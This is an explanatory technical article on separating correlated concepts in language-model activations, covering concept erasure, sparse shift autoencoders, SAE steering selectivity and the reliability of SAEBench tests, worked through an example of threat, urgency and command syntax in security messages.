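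The two inputs need to differ in more than the target concept. If they differed only in the threat, copying the entire activation vector would pass the test just as well as copying a clean threat direction. Makelov and colleagues guard against a related problem with SAEs. A dictionary with one latent for every combination of attributes could represent each sentence with a single latent, so exchanging that latent would replace all the attributes at once. They therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes.

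### Erasing a concept, and what goes with it

Instead of finding the threat direction, the engineer could try to remove urgency and keep the rest. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact method for making a concept unreadable by any linear classifier. It proves that this happens if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every value of the concept. For a concept that is either present or absent, let δ be the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activation vectors. The edit is

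h_new = h − δ·(δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ))/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

It subtracts a multiple of δ from each vector, and the multiple depends on the vector. Among all linear edits that make the averages equal, it changes the vectors least, measured by squared distance.

Erasing urgency from the confounded messages damages the threat signal, because δ is itself a difference of means. Leaving command syntax aside, δ = w_U + 0.6w_S. Erasing this combination means that adding a unit of urgency now has the same effect as subtracting 0.6 units of threat. All that remains of the two concepts is the single quantity s − 0.6u:

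| Message | Share of messages | Threat reading before | What remains after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Calm threat | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Urgent, no threat | 10% | 0 | −0.6 |
| Urgent threat | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |

The averages for urgent and calm messages are now equal, at 0.2 each, so the erasure has worked as defined. But the most common kind of threat has moved much closer to messages with no threat, so noise will make the two overlap more. Urgent threats also still have a lower value than calm ones, and a nonlinear classifier could recover urgency perfectly because 0.4 and −0.6 occur only in urgent messages.

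He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear readers. If the wanted and unwanted concepts are correlated, any edit that makes the unwanted concept unreadable both across all the data and within each group of the wanted concept also destroys the linear signal for the wanted concept. They split the covariance between the activation vector and the unwanted concept into a part found within the groups and a part that exists only because the two concepts are correlated. Standard erasure removes the sum of these parts.

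Their alternative removes only the part found within the groups. In the example, urgent and calm messages differ by w_U both among threats and among non-threats, so the edit removes w_U and leaves s untouched. A classifier can then still guess urgency from the threat, because 80% of threats are urgent. That guess relies on how the messages were distributed and requires no information about tone.

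He and colleagues tested both edits on image models. In 19,237 chest X-rays, 88% of the images that showed a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung. The researchers tried to hide the tube while keeping the diagnosis readable. After standard erasure, the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis. The edit within groups recovered most of the lost accuracy on the diagnosis and leaked about as much as standard erasure. The guarantee holds only for linear readers and only on the data used to fit the edit.

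Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose another remedy, an edit that makes the unwanted concept unreadable while preserving the covariance between the activation vector and the wanted concept. For threat and urgency, this restores the average gap between threats and other messages, but the values are still multiples of s − 0.6u. They prove that the extra condition doesn't change the predictions of a linear classifier retrained afterwards without regularization. It can matter when the later layers are frozen, as in a language model, because those layers were trained on the old directions. For separating concepts, it is better to estimate δ from balanced messages, where it equals w_U and erasing it doesn't affect the threat concept.

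### Learning from differences between pairs

Labelling every message for three concepts is laborious. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only pairs of texts that differ in some concepts and agree in others, with no labels for which concepts changed. The method subtracts one text's activation vector from the other's and trains an autoencoder on the difference. The subtraction cancels whatever the texts share, so the autoencoder only has to represent the changes. A sparsity limit makes it represent each pair with as few changes as possible.

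For example, changing "Ana will replace the dusty router at some point" to "Ana, replace the hacked router at some point" changes the activation vector by w_S + w_C. Both sentences share the router, Ana and the calm tone, so their contributions cancel.

Joshi and colleagues prove that the method finds the true concept directions, except for their order and scale, if several assumptions hold:

- The activation vector is a linear function of the concepts.
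- The directions of the changing concepts are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than dimensions.
- The changes are varied enough to cover every direction in the space of changing concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes to every other concept.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously, and those within a pair are not tied to each other by a fixed linear relationship.

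Without the sparsity limit, the autoencoder can recover only the space that the concepts span, and each learned direction could change all the concepts. The proof adds the limit and shows that any set of directions that mixes the concepts needs more active latents on average than the true set.

The condition on fixed concepts can be met without pairs that change only one concept. The engineer could use some pairs that change threat and urgency, some that change urgency and command syntax, and some that change threat and command syntax. These meet the condition because each concept stays fixed in some pairs while the other two change.

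The condition on sizes is harder to meet. Suppose every concept that changes in these pairs goes from absent to present by exactly one unit. Each difference is then w_S + w_U, w_U + w_C or w_S + w_C. A dictionary of these three sums reconstructs every difference perfectly with one active latent, while the true dictionary needs two, so the sparsity limit favors the wrong dictionary. Varying the severity of the threats and the degree of urgency prevents this. Whether a sentence is imperative is closer to yes-or-no, so the guarantee fits command syntax least well, and it would be sensible to add pairs that change only the grammar.

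In practice, the results depend a lot on the data. Joshi and colleagues scored each method by the average correlation between the concepts and their best-matching latents in Gemma 2 2B:

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Public SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts, one changed per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Two concepts, up to two changed per pair | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
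| Biographies with gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Refusals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The large advantage with correlated concepts is encouraging, but it was measured on single words with artificial variation. On biographies and refusals, labels helped more than the method's guarantee did. An engineer who already has labels for threat, urgency and grammar should start with those labels.

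### Concepts that always occur together

No amount of data helps if the concepts never come apart. If every threat is urgent and nothing else is, then s = u in every message, and

h = b + s(w_S + w_U)

For any vector v, replacing w_S with w_S + v and w_U with w_U − v gives the same activation vectors. The data therefore determines only the sum of the two directions. Assuming that they are perpendicular unit vectors doesn't determine them either, because in three or more dimensions infinitely many such pairs have the same sum.

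Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, state this limit for both supervised and unsupervised methods. They add that a couple of examples in which the concepts don't vary together make separation possible in theory. In practice a few exceptions may not be enough, and most of the methods they tested got worse once the correlation passed 0.5. Suppose threats and urgency each appear in half of the messages, and are both present or both absent in 99% of them. Their correlation is 0.98, and a regression needs about 25 times as many messages as it would with uncorrelated labels. A single calm threat can also differ from the other messages in topic, length or source, and the regression would count those differences as the absence of urgency.

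An engineer who has no examples of one concept without the other needs information from elsewhere. It could come from other text in which the concepts appear separately, or from a person who can tell what a unit responds to.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used both labelled examples and edits in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on short professional biographies, keeping only those of male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore matched profession in every training example, so the classifier could get them all right by detecting gender alone. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

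They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The classifier learned mostly gender. On the balanced test, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time.

To repair it, they estimated how much setting each SAE latent to zero would change the classifier's performance, and found 67 latents with a sizeable effect. They then read the samples of general web text and other writing on which each latent was most active, and looked at which words the latent made the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Many of these promoted language associated with women in biographies of women. They switched off all 55, and in another version also retrained the classifier on the same confounded biographies with those latents still off.

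| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

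The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession had the lowest accuracy. A gender accuracy near 50% means the answers no longer depend on gender. With retraining, the edited classifier came very close to one trained on balanced labels, although its own training data included no biographies of female professors or male nurses.

The extra information came from outside the training labels, so this doesn't contradict the limit. The SAEs provided candidate units without using those labels, and people recognized which ones were about gender. The same edit failed with neurons because the researchers could interpret hardly any of them. Even when they used balanced labels to choose which neurons to switch off, the result was much worse than with SAE latents. This is some of the best evidence that splitting units into more readable parts has a practical use.

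The test was fairly easy in some respects. Gender has obvious markers in English, such as "she" and "his", so a person can recognize a latent for it from a few samples. The researchers also knew which confound they had built in. Urgency has fewer clear markers, and hedging could leave some of it in the threat latents, so switching off the urgency latents wouldn't remove all of it. Switching off a latent for urgent threats would remove both concepts.

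Other researchers have since automated parts of the human judgement. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) selects the latents that contribute most to a probe for gender, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) ranks latents with a sparse linear classifier before a person picks out those related to gender. Automatic selection is faster, but it can't identify which latents to remove if the probe's training examples confound gender with profession.

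### A procedure for threat, urgency and command syntax

The engineer can combine these methods, starting with the cheapest step:

1. **Count the combinations.** Label a sample of ordinary messages for all three concepts and find the rarest of the eight combinations. Calm threats phrased as statements and urgent commands about harmless things will probably be the scarcest.

2. **Collect counterexamples.** Write or search for at least a few hundred messages in each rare combination, from several topics and sources. Incident reports supply calm threats, and recipes and sports coaching supply urgent commands. Include shell commands, and messages that use words like "hack" harmlessly. Vary the severity and urgency instead of using one fixed phrase for each.

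3. **Set some combinations aside.** For instance, keep every urgent threat phrased as a statement out of the training data, along with some topics and sentence patterns from the other combinations. Makelov and colleagues did something similar by testing on a sentence template, names, objects and places that they hadn't used for fitting.

4. **Fit the three directions together.** Use a joint regression, and compare its threat direction with the difference of means on a balanced subset. If the two disagree by more than sampling error, an interaction between the concepts or an unlabelled confound is likely. Then compute a reading vector that has a dot product of 1 with the threat direction and 0 with the other two.

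5. **Swap one concept at a time.** Choose pairs that differ in all three concepts, transfer only the threat, and compare the model's output with its output on a real message that has the new combination. If no calm threats exist in the available data, inspect SAE latents and remove the ones that respond to tone, as Marks and colleagues did for gender, but treat the result as provisional until some turn up.

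6. **Predict the combination that was set aside.** If the concepts add up, the average activation vector for urgent threats phrased as statements should be close to b + w_S + w_U. The threat reading should be about the same for these messages as for other threats of equal severity. If the reading changes with the tone, the direction still contains urgency or the model combines the two concepts, and a new set of counterexamples that varies tone within a single kind of threat can help to tell which.

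## Testing whether separated concepts are independent

An engineer who has worked through that procedure might report that threat and urgency are now "separate". This could mean any of three things:

- The threat unit responds to threats and to nothing else.
- The threat unit and the urgency unit act on separate subspaces, so changing both has the same effect as adding up the effects of changing each.
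- Changing the threat unit changes the threat in the model's output and leaves the tone and grammar alone.

A unit that responds only to threats is enough for a threat alarm. But making a model less reactive to threats without flattening its tone requires changing one without affecting the other, and evidence about what a unit responds to can't show that this will work. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behavior.

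### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues tested all three claims. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences and labels each one for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past, negative and fantasy. The grammar produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. To make two concepts correlate, they added training sentences that contained both. They did this mainly for science and positive sentiment, and in a second experiment for past tense and passive voice.

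They trained four kinds of SAE on activation vectors from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B: the familiar ReLU and top-k designs, SpADE, and the sparse shift autoencoder. SpADE's latents respond to how close an activation vector is to learned points, while the sparse shift autoencoder learns from differences between pairs of texts. For comparison, they tested probes, the models' own neurons, an untrained SAE and public SAEs trained on ordinary text.

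For each value of a concept, such as "science", the test selected the latent that correlated with it most in the training data. It then measured the correlation again on test sentences in which the four concepts varied independently. If a latent merges two concepts, its correlation with each one falls on these sentences. Suppose a latent's activity is s + u, where s stands for threats and u for urgency, and the two always coincide in training. Its correlation with threats is 1 on the training data, but if the two concepts are independent and equally variable in the test sentences, it drops to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

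Probes scored much higher than the other methods until the training correlation reached 0.9, where they got much worse. Their scores and those of SpADE were steady up to 0.5 and declined beyond it. The average for sparse shift autoencoders was lower but stayed steady up to 1. This is weak evidence that they separate correlated concepts, because an average over four concepts can stay level even if the two that always coincide remain merged.

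The public SAEs did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the grammar's sentences, and they were far better at detecting the past tense. An engineer may therefore not need to train a new SAE on security messages.

Mueller and colleagues also measured how each latent's usefulness is divided among the concepts. Let R_ij be the share of latent i's importance that comes from predicting concept j, with the shares adding up to 1. The latent's disentanglement score is

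D_i = 1 + sum of R_ij log R_ij over all concepts j

where the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. The score is 1 if the latent helps to predict only one concept, and 0 if it is equally useful for all of them. The sum unit from the eight-sentence test, with weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, would score only about 0.06 if its importance followed its weights.

The SAE latents scored high on this measure, and the models' neurons did not. This is good evidence that SAEs can produce units that mostly track one concept. But a companion score, which is high when a single latent carries most of a concept, was low. Probes trained on a limited number of latents generally improved little beyond about ten latents, though with ReLU SAEs they were still improving at 50. Each concept was therefore spread over many latents, even though most latents tracked only one.

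### Steering one latent moves other concepts

These results led Mueller and colleagues to expect steering to be selective. Changing one of the ten or so latents for a concept might affect that concept only weakly, but it should hardly affect other concepts.

To test this, they took the best-correlated latent for each concept value and set it to five times its highest activity in the training data. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back afterwards, so that only the edit could change the output. Probes on the model's final layer then measured how much the log-odds of every concept changed. If E(i→j) is the change in concept j from steering the latent for concept i, the two scores are

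selectivity of latent i = |E(i→i)| / (sum of |E(i→j)| over the other concepts)

independence of concept i = |E(i→i)| / (sum of |E(j→i)| over the other concepts' latents)

Selectivity is low if steering the threat latent also changes urgency. Independence is low if steering other latents also changes threat. At a selectivity of 1, the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect. The average selectivity was below that for every SAE:

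| SAE | Pythia-70M, training correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma 2 2B, 0.1 | Gemma 2 2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-k | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

At a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine values of the other concepts, so a typical side effect is a bit less than half the size of the intended effect. Some latents did much better than average, but the highest selectivity was only 1.29.

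Correlation between concepts in the SAE's training data doesn't explain these results well. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 made the top-k SAE less selective on Pythia-70M and more selective on Gemma 2 2B. The correlation did seem to affect some generated text. After the prompt "Once upon a time," steering Gemma towards science with an SAE trained on uncorrelated concepts produced a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. When science and positive sentiment had always coincided in the SAE's training data, the story described the girl as "brave".

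Some of the measured side effects could be probe errors. On ordinary sentences, each probe was accurate for its own concept and at chance for the others. But setting a latent to five times its usual maximum can produce activation vectors unlike any the researchers used to check the probes.

A bigger problem for the engineer is that models may link concepts for good reasons. A threat is a reason to hurry, so even a direction that represents only threat could make the model's output more urgent. The engineer can estimate this effect by replacing "dusty" with "hacked" in the router sentences and measuring how much more urgent the model's continuations become. Only an increase in urgency beyond that amount is evidence that the latent mixes threat with urgency.

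### How effects can add without being independent

Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once and compared the result with the sum of the two separate effects. The prediction was almost perfect, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE they tested. They call latents disjoint if their effects add in this way. An invented example shows how disjoint latents can still have large side effects:

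| Latent steered | Change in threat | Change in urgency | Change in command syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Urgency | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| Both | +1.3 | +3.2 | +1.5 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the other two, so the latents are disjoint. But the threat latent has a selectivity of 1.0/(1.2 + 0.8) = 0.5, and steering it adds more urgency than threat.

Two latents can each be selective when steered alone, but have effects that don't add when steered together. Suppose steering the threat latent changes only the threat and steering the urgency latent changes only the urgency, but steering both also makes the model start giving commands. An engineer who had tested them one at a time would have predicted no commands.

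There is a simple reason to expect effects to add. If steering the threat latent adds the vector a to the activation vector, and steering the urgency latent adds b, steering both adds a + b. As long as the rest of the model responds roughly linearly, represented by a matrix L, the change in the output is

L(a + b) = La + Lb

This holds whatever directions a and b have, even if La contains plenty of urgency. An R² near 1 shows that the later layers respond nearly linearly to these edits, but it doesn't measure side effects. It shows even less for the sparse shift autoencoders, because the researchers trained them on the final layer, which the probes also read, and a linear probe's output is a linear function of the activation vector.

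Mueller and colleagues conclude that showing that two features operate in separate spaces does not establish selectivity. This applies to any method when researchers defend its units on the grounds that their directions are at right angles.

### Latents that detect and latents that control

A latent can detect a concept well but have little influence on whether the model writes about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which affect what the model writes. Mueller and colleagues report that Arad et al. found almost no overlap between the two groups.

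In the prompt "Someone is using your account. You should", a latent that detects threats would be active on the first sentence. A different latent might make words like "change" and "immediately" more likely to come next, and might also be active just before an instruction in a recipe. The threat detector would correlate better with a threat label, but steering the other latent would change the model's advice more.

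What activates an SAE latent can differ from what steering it does, because its activation depends on its encoder, while the effect of steering depends on its decoder direction and on how later layers use that direction. A latent may help reconstruct activation vectors accurately even if later layers barely use its direction to predict the next word.

Mueller and colleagues had chosen latents by how well they detected each concept, which might have explained the poor selectivity. They therefore repeated the experiment with latents chosen by gradient attribution, which multiplies a latent's activity by the output probe's sensitivity to that latent to estimate how much the probe's score depends on the latent being active. The new latents changed their target concepts much more but were slightly less selective. This is unsurprising, because gradient attribution favors large effects on the target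 and ignores effects on everything else.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a similar gap when comparing whole SAEs. It trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and ranked them by interpretability and by usefulness for steering. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, was about 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected for unrelated rankings.

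### Two common tests and their audit

Most researchers evaluate an SAE with SAEBench, a standard collection of tests, rather than building a labelled grammar. Two of these tests seem to measure whether the separated concepts are independent.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender from a profession classifier. Instead of having people judge the latents, it switches off the N latents whose average activity differs most between the two genders. The score, measured on balanced examples, is

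(accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

where biased accuracy is that of the original classifier and unbiased accuracy comes from one trained on balanced data. By this formula, switching off the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues picked by hand would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a separate probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions. It then switches off the N latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much accuracy each probe loses. The score is the targeted probe's loss minus the average loss of the other probes. If the probe for nurses loses 12 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, the score is 0.10.

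*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) recommends against using either test. Chanin ran every test five times on the same SAE. With 10 latents switched off, TPP scores averaged 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.010. With 50 switched off, the average was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by at least 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart.

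The scores also moved in the wrong direction as Chanin followed four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. With 50 or more latents turned off, TPP scores fell for all four SAEs. SCR scores fell for two, even at the standard setting of ten latents.

The most serious evidence against SCR comes from a test on artificial activation vectors built from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these vectors, using five designs and 4,096 latents per SAE. Chanin also built a correct dictionary by hand from the true directions and exact activity of the 4,096 most common features. At the standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the correct dictionary.

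Chanin also compared the trained SAEs' scores with how closely their directions matched the true ones. SCR's rank correlation with this measure of quality was +0.65 with ten latents switched off, but −0.64 with 500 off. This is probably because a good dictionary represents the unwanted concept with only a few latents, so switching off 500 removes mostly unrelated information. For TPP with ten latents off, the correlation was −0.03 for features the SAEs had room to learn and +0.42 for features they had no room for, where a good test should show no relationship.

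SCR's correlation was a reasonable +0.65 at the standard setting, but it ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often the artificial features occurred or how much their strengths varied. This is a good reason not to use SCR to choose between SAEs. But Marks and colleagues showed that the idea behind it works for a single application if people inspect the latents and test the edited classifier on balanced examples.

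### Shuffled and random dictionaries

Another way to check a test is to give it an SAE that is obviously broken. Chanin took a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its decoder, so that every latent was active on the same inputs as before but had another latent's direction. Chanin also made a version with random weights and about the same number of active latents. The scores were:

| Test | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
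|---|---|---|---|
| Classification from five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated explanations | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The classification and explanation tests didn't detect the shuffled decoder because they use only the latents' activity. They can show that a latent detects threats well, but not what steering it would do, since the result would be the same if the latent had an unrelated direction. The score of 0.744 for random weights is also a useful baseline, because an engineer might otherwise mistake such a score for modest success.

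RAVEL tests whether a method can change one attribute at a time. Of the tests Chanin still recommends, it is the most relevant to selective control. *Ravel* (2024) introduced it to compare how well different methods separate the several roles a neuron can play. The SAEBench version gave very consistent results in repeated runs. However, the city attributes in the test are facts with definite answers, unlike tone, and the test currently works only with Gemma 2 2B.

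Chanin found classification from a few latents to be the most reliable test overall, especially a version with 113 tasks. But it is still poor at distinguishing good SAEs from very good ones. On the artificial data, almost every SAE classified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A good score also doesn't make an SAE the best detector available. According to Chanin, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that SAEs did worse as detectors than plain logistic regression when data was scarce, labels were noisy, or the test data differed from the training data.

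Completely random weights are an easy baseline to beat. Korznikov and colleagues used a harder one, in which they froze part of the SAE at its random starting values and trained the rest. In one version they froze the decoder, so the directions were random, and in another they froze the encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change only slightly.

When the researchers replaced the language model's activation vectors with reconstructions, the soft-frozen SAEs preserved the model's predictions about as well as ordinary ReLU SAEs, and sometimes better. Fully trained SAEs outperformed the frozen versions by only 3–8% at classification from five latents. In Korznikov and colleagues' simulation, three of four SAE designs missed most of the true features despite explaining about 71% of the variance.

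These results don't conflict with Chanin's, because the frozen SAEs still had trained parts that could adapt to the random ones. But the engineer should compare a threat latent with the best latent from a frozen SAE, as well as with a random direction. If the frozen SAE's latent detects threats equally well, the detection score is no evidence that training found the model's own threat direction. Korznikov and colleagues argue more broadly that current scores are too weak to distinguish learned features from random structure. This seems right for reconstruction but too strong for every test, since trained SAEs kept some advantage in classification.

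### Comparing latents with neurons

Even a very imperfect SAE could separate concepts better than the model's own neurons do. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with neurons on Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1, using five labelled text datasets.

They first found the 80 units with the highest average activity for each concept and measured how many of those units all the concepts shared. For parts of speech in Gemma, the overlap was about 38% among neurons, 18% among the latents of an SAE with about 16,000 latents, and lower still with about 65,000 latents.

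But a shared unit may still respond differently to each concept, so they also compared the full range of its activity. For k concepts, a unit's separability is

√((H(all concepts pooled) − average H within each concept) / log₂ k)

where H is the entropy of the unit's activity in bits. The score is 0 if the activity looks the same for every concept and 1 if the ranges never overlap. For example, a simple on-off unit that is active on 90% of threats and 10% of urgent messages scores 0.73. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the score is 0.17.

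| Text collection | Neurons | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBpedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Types of name | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAEs performed best on every collection, though the improvement was smallest for emotions, which are probably the closest to urgency. In an earlier version of the study, Fereidouni and colleagues found that increasing sparsity didn't always help. Cutting the number of active latents from 116 to 55 lowered separability by 18% on a collection of movie-review sentences.

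A unit can have high separability and still respond to several concepts. The sum unit gives a different value for each concept alone, so without noise it would score perfectly on messages that each contain just one concept. But it gives the same value for a calm threat and a harmless urgent command. The test doesn't detect this problem when every text has a single label, as in the news collection, where an article counts as world, sports, business or science. The score may also favor sparse units, because a unit that is active for only one concept automatically scores 1, which can easily happen by chance if the unit is rarely active.

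The experiments on removing concepts are more convincing because they measure side effects. Fereidouni and colleagues scored each edit by how much accuracy it removed for the target concept, minus the average loss for the others. Their own method reduces a unit's activity x to

(1 − π(x))·x

where π(x) is the probability that activity at this level came from the target concept. It makes this change only near the concept's usual range. If an activity of 3 is four times as likely for a threat as for the only alternative, π is 0.8 and the edit reduces 3 to 0.6.

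With this method, edits to SAE latents were more selective than edits to neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Edits to latents were more selective in all 40 with another method that only partly suppresses units, but in just 19 when the researchers switched units off completely. SAEs can therefore improve selectivity, but much of the benefit depends on editing latents gently. This is compatible with the large side effects that Mueller and colleagues found, since a latent can have such effects and still be more selective than a neuron. Mueller and colleagues also pushed latents far above their normal range, while Fereidouni and colleagues reduced them.

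### What each test can show about threat, urgency and command syntax

The engineer could use these tests for different purposes:

| Test | What it can show about the three concepts | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on balanced sentences | Whether a latent still tracks threats when tone and grammar vary independently | Whether the model uses that latent |
| Disentanglement score | Whether the threat latent also helps to predict urgency or command syntax | What steering the latent would change |
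| Steering one latent at a time | Whether adding threat also changes the tone or grammar of the output | Whether the latent is mixed or the model treats threats as urgent |
| Steering two latents together | Whether the combined effect is predictable from the separate ones | Whether either latent is selective |
| SCR, with hand-checked latents | Whether removing urgency latents stops a threat classifier from relying on tone | Which of two SAEs is better |
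| Separability | Whether a unit's activity differs between messages that contain one concept each | How to read a message that contains several |

A probe trained on balanced data is the obvious choice for an alarm, because the engineer can name the concepts and probes were the best detectors in the tests by Mueller and colleagues. Steering needs more evidence, so the engineer should try several strengths within the latent's normal range and measure all three concepts in the model's continuations each time. People who don't know which latent was steered can rate the continuations, so that the results don't depend on probes alone.

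The published results may not transfer directly to larger models. Pythia-70M is so small that its ordinary output can loop, as in "the one who is the one who is the one", which makes it a poor model for studying tone. Gemma 2 2B writes better but is also far smaller than today's leading models. Larger models might separate concepts more cleanly, or they might connect a threat more strongly with the need to hurry.

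The artificial sentences also make the concepts unusually easy to recognize. The grammar marks the passive voice with standard verb forms and often marks sentiment with words like "brilliant" and "malevolent". Command syntax has similarly clear markers, but urgency often doesn't. Mueller and colleagues also studied only categories, whereas threats and urgency vary in degree. Selectivity was poor even under these favorable conditions, which should concern the engineer, but the exact scores don't reliably predict how another model will respond to real security messages.
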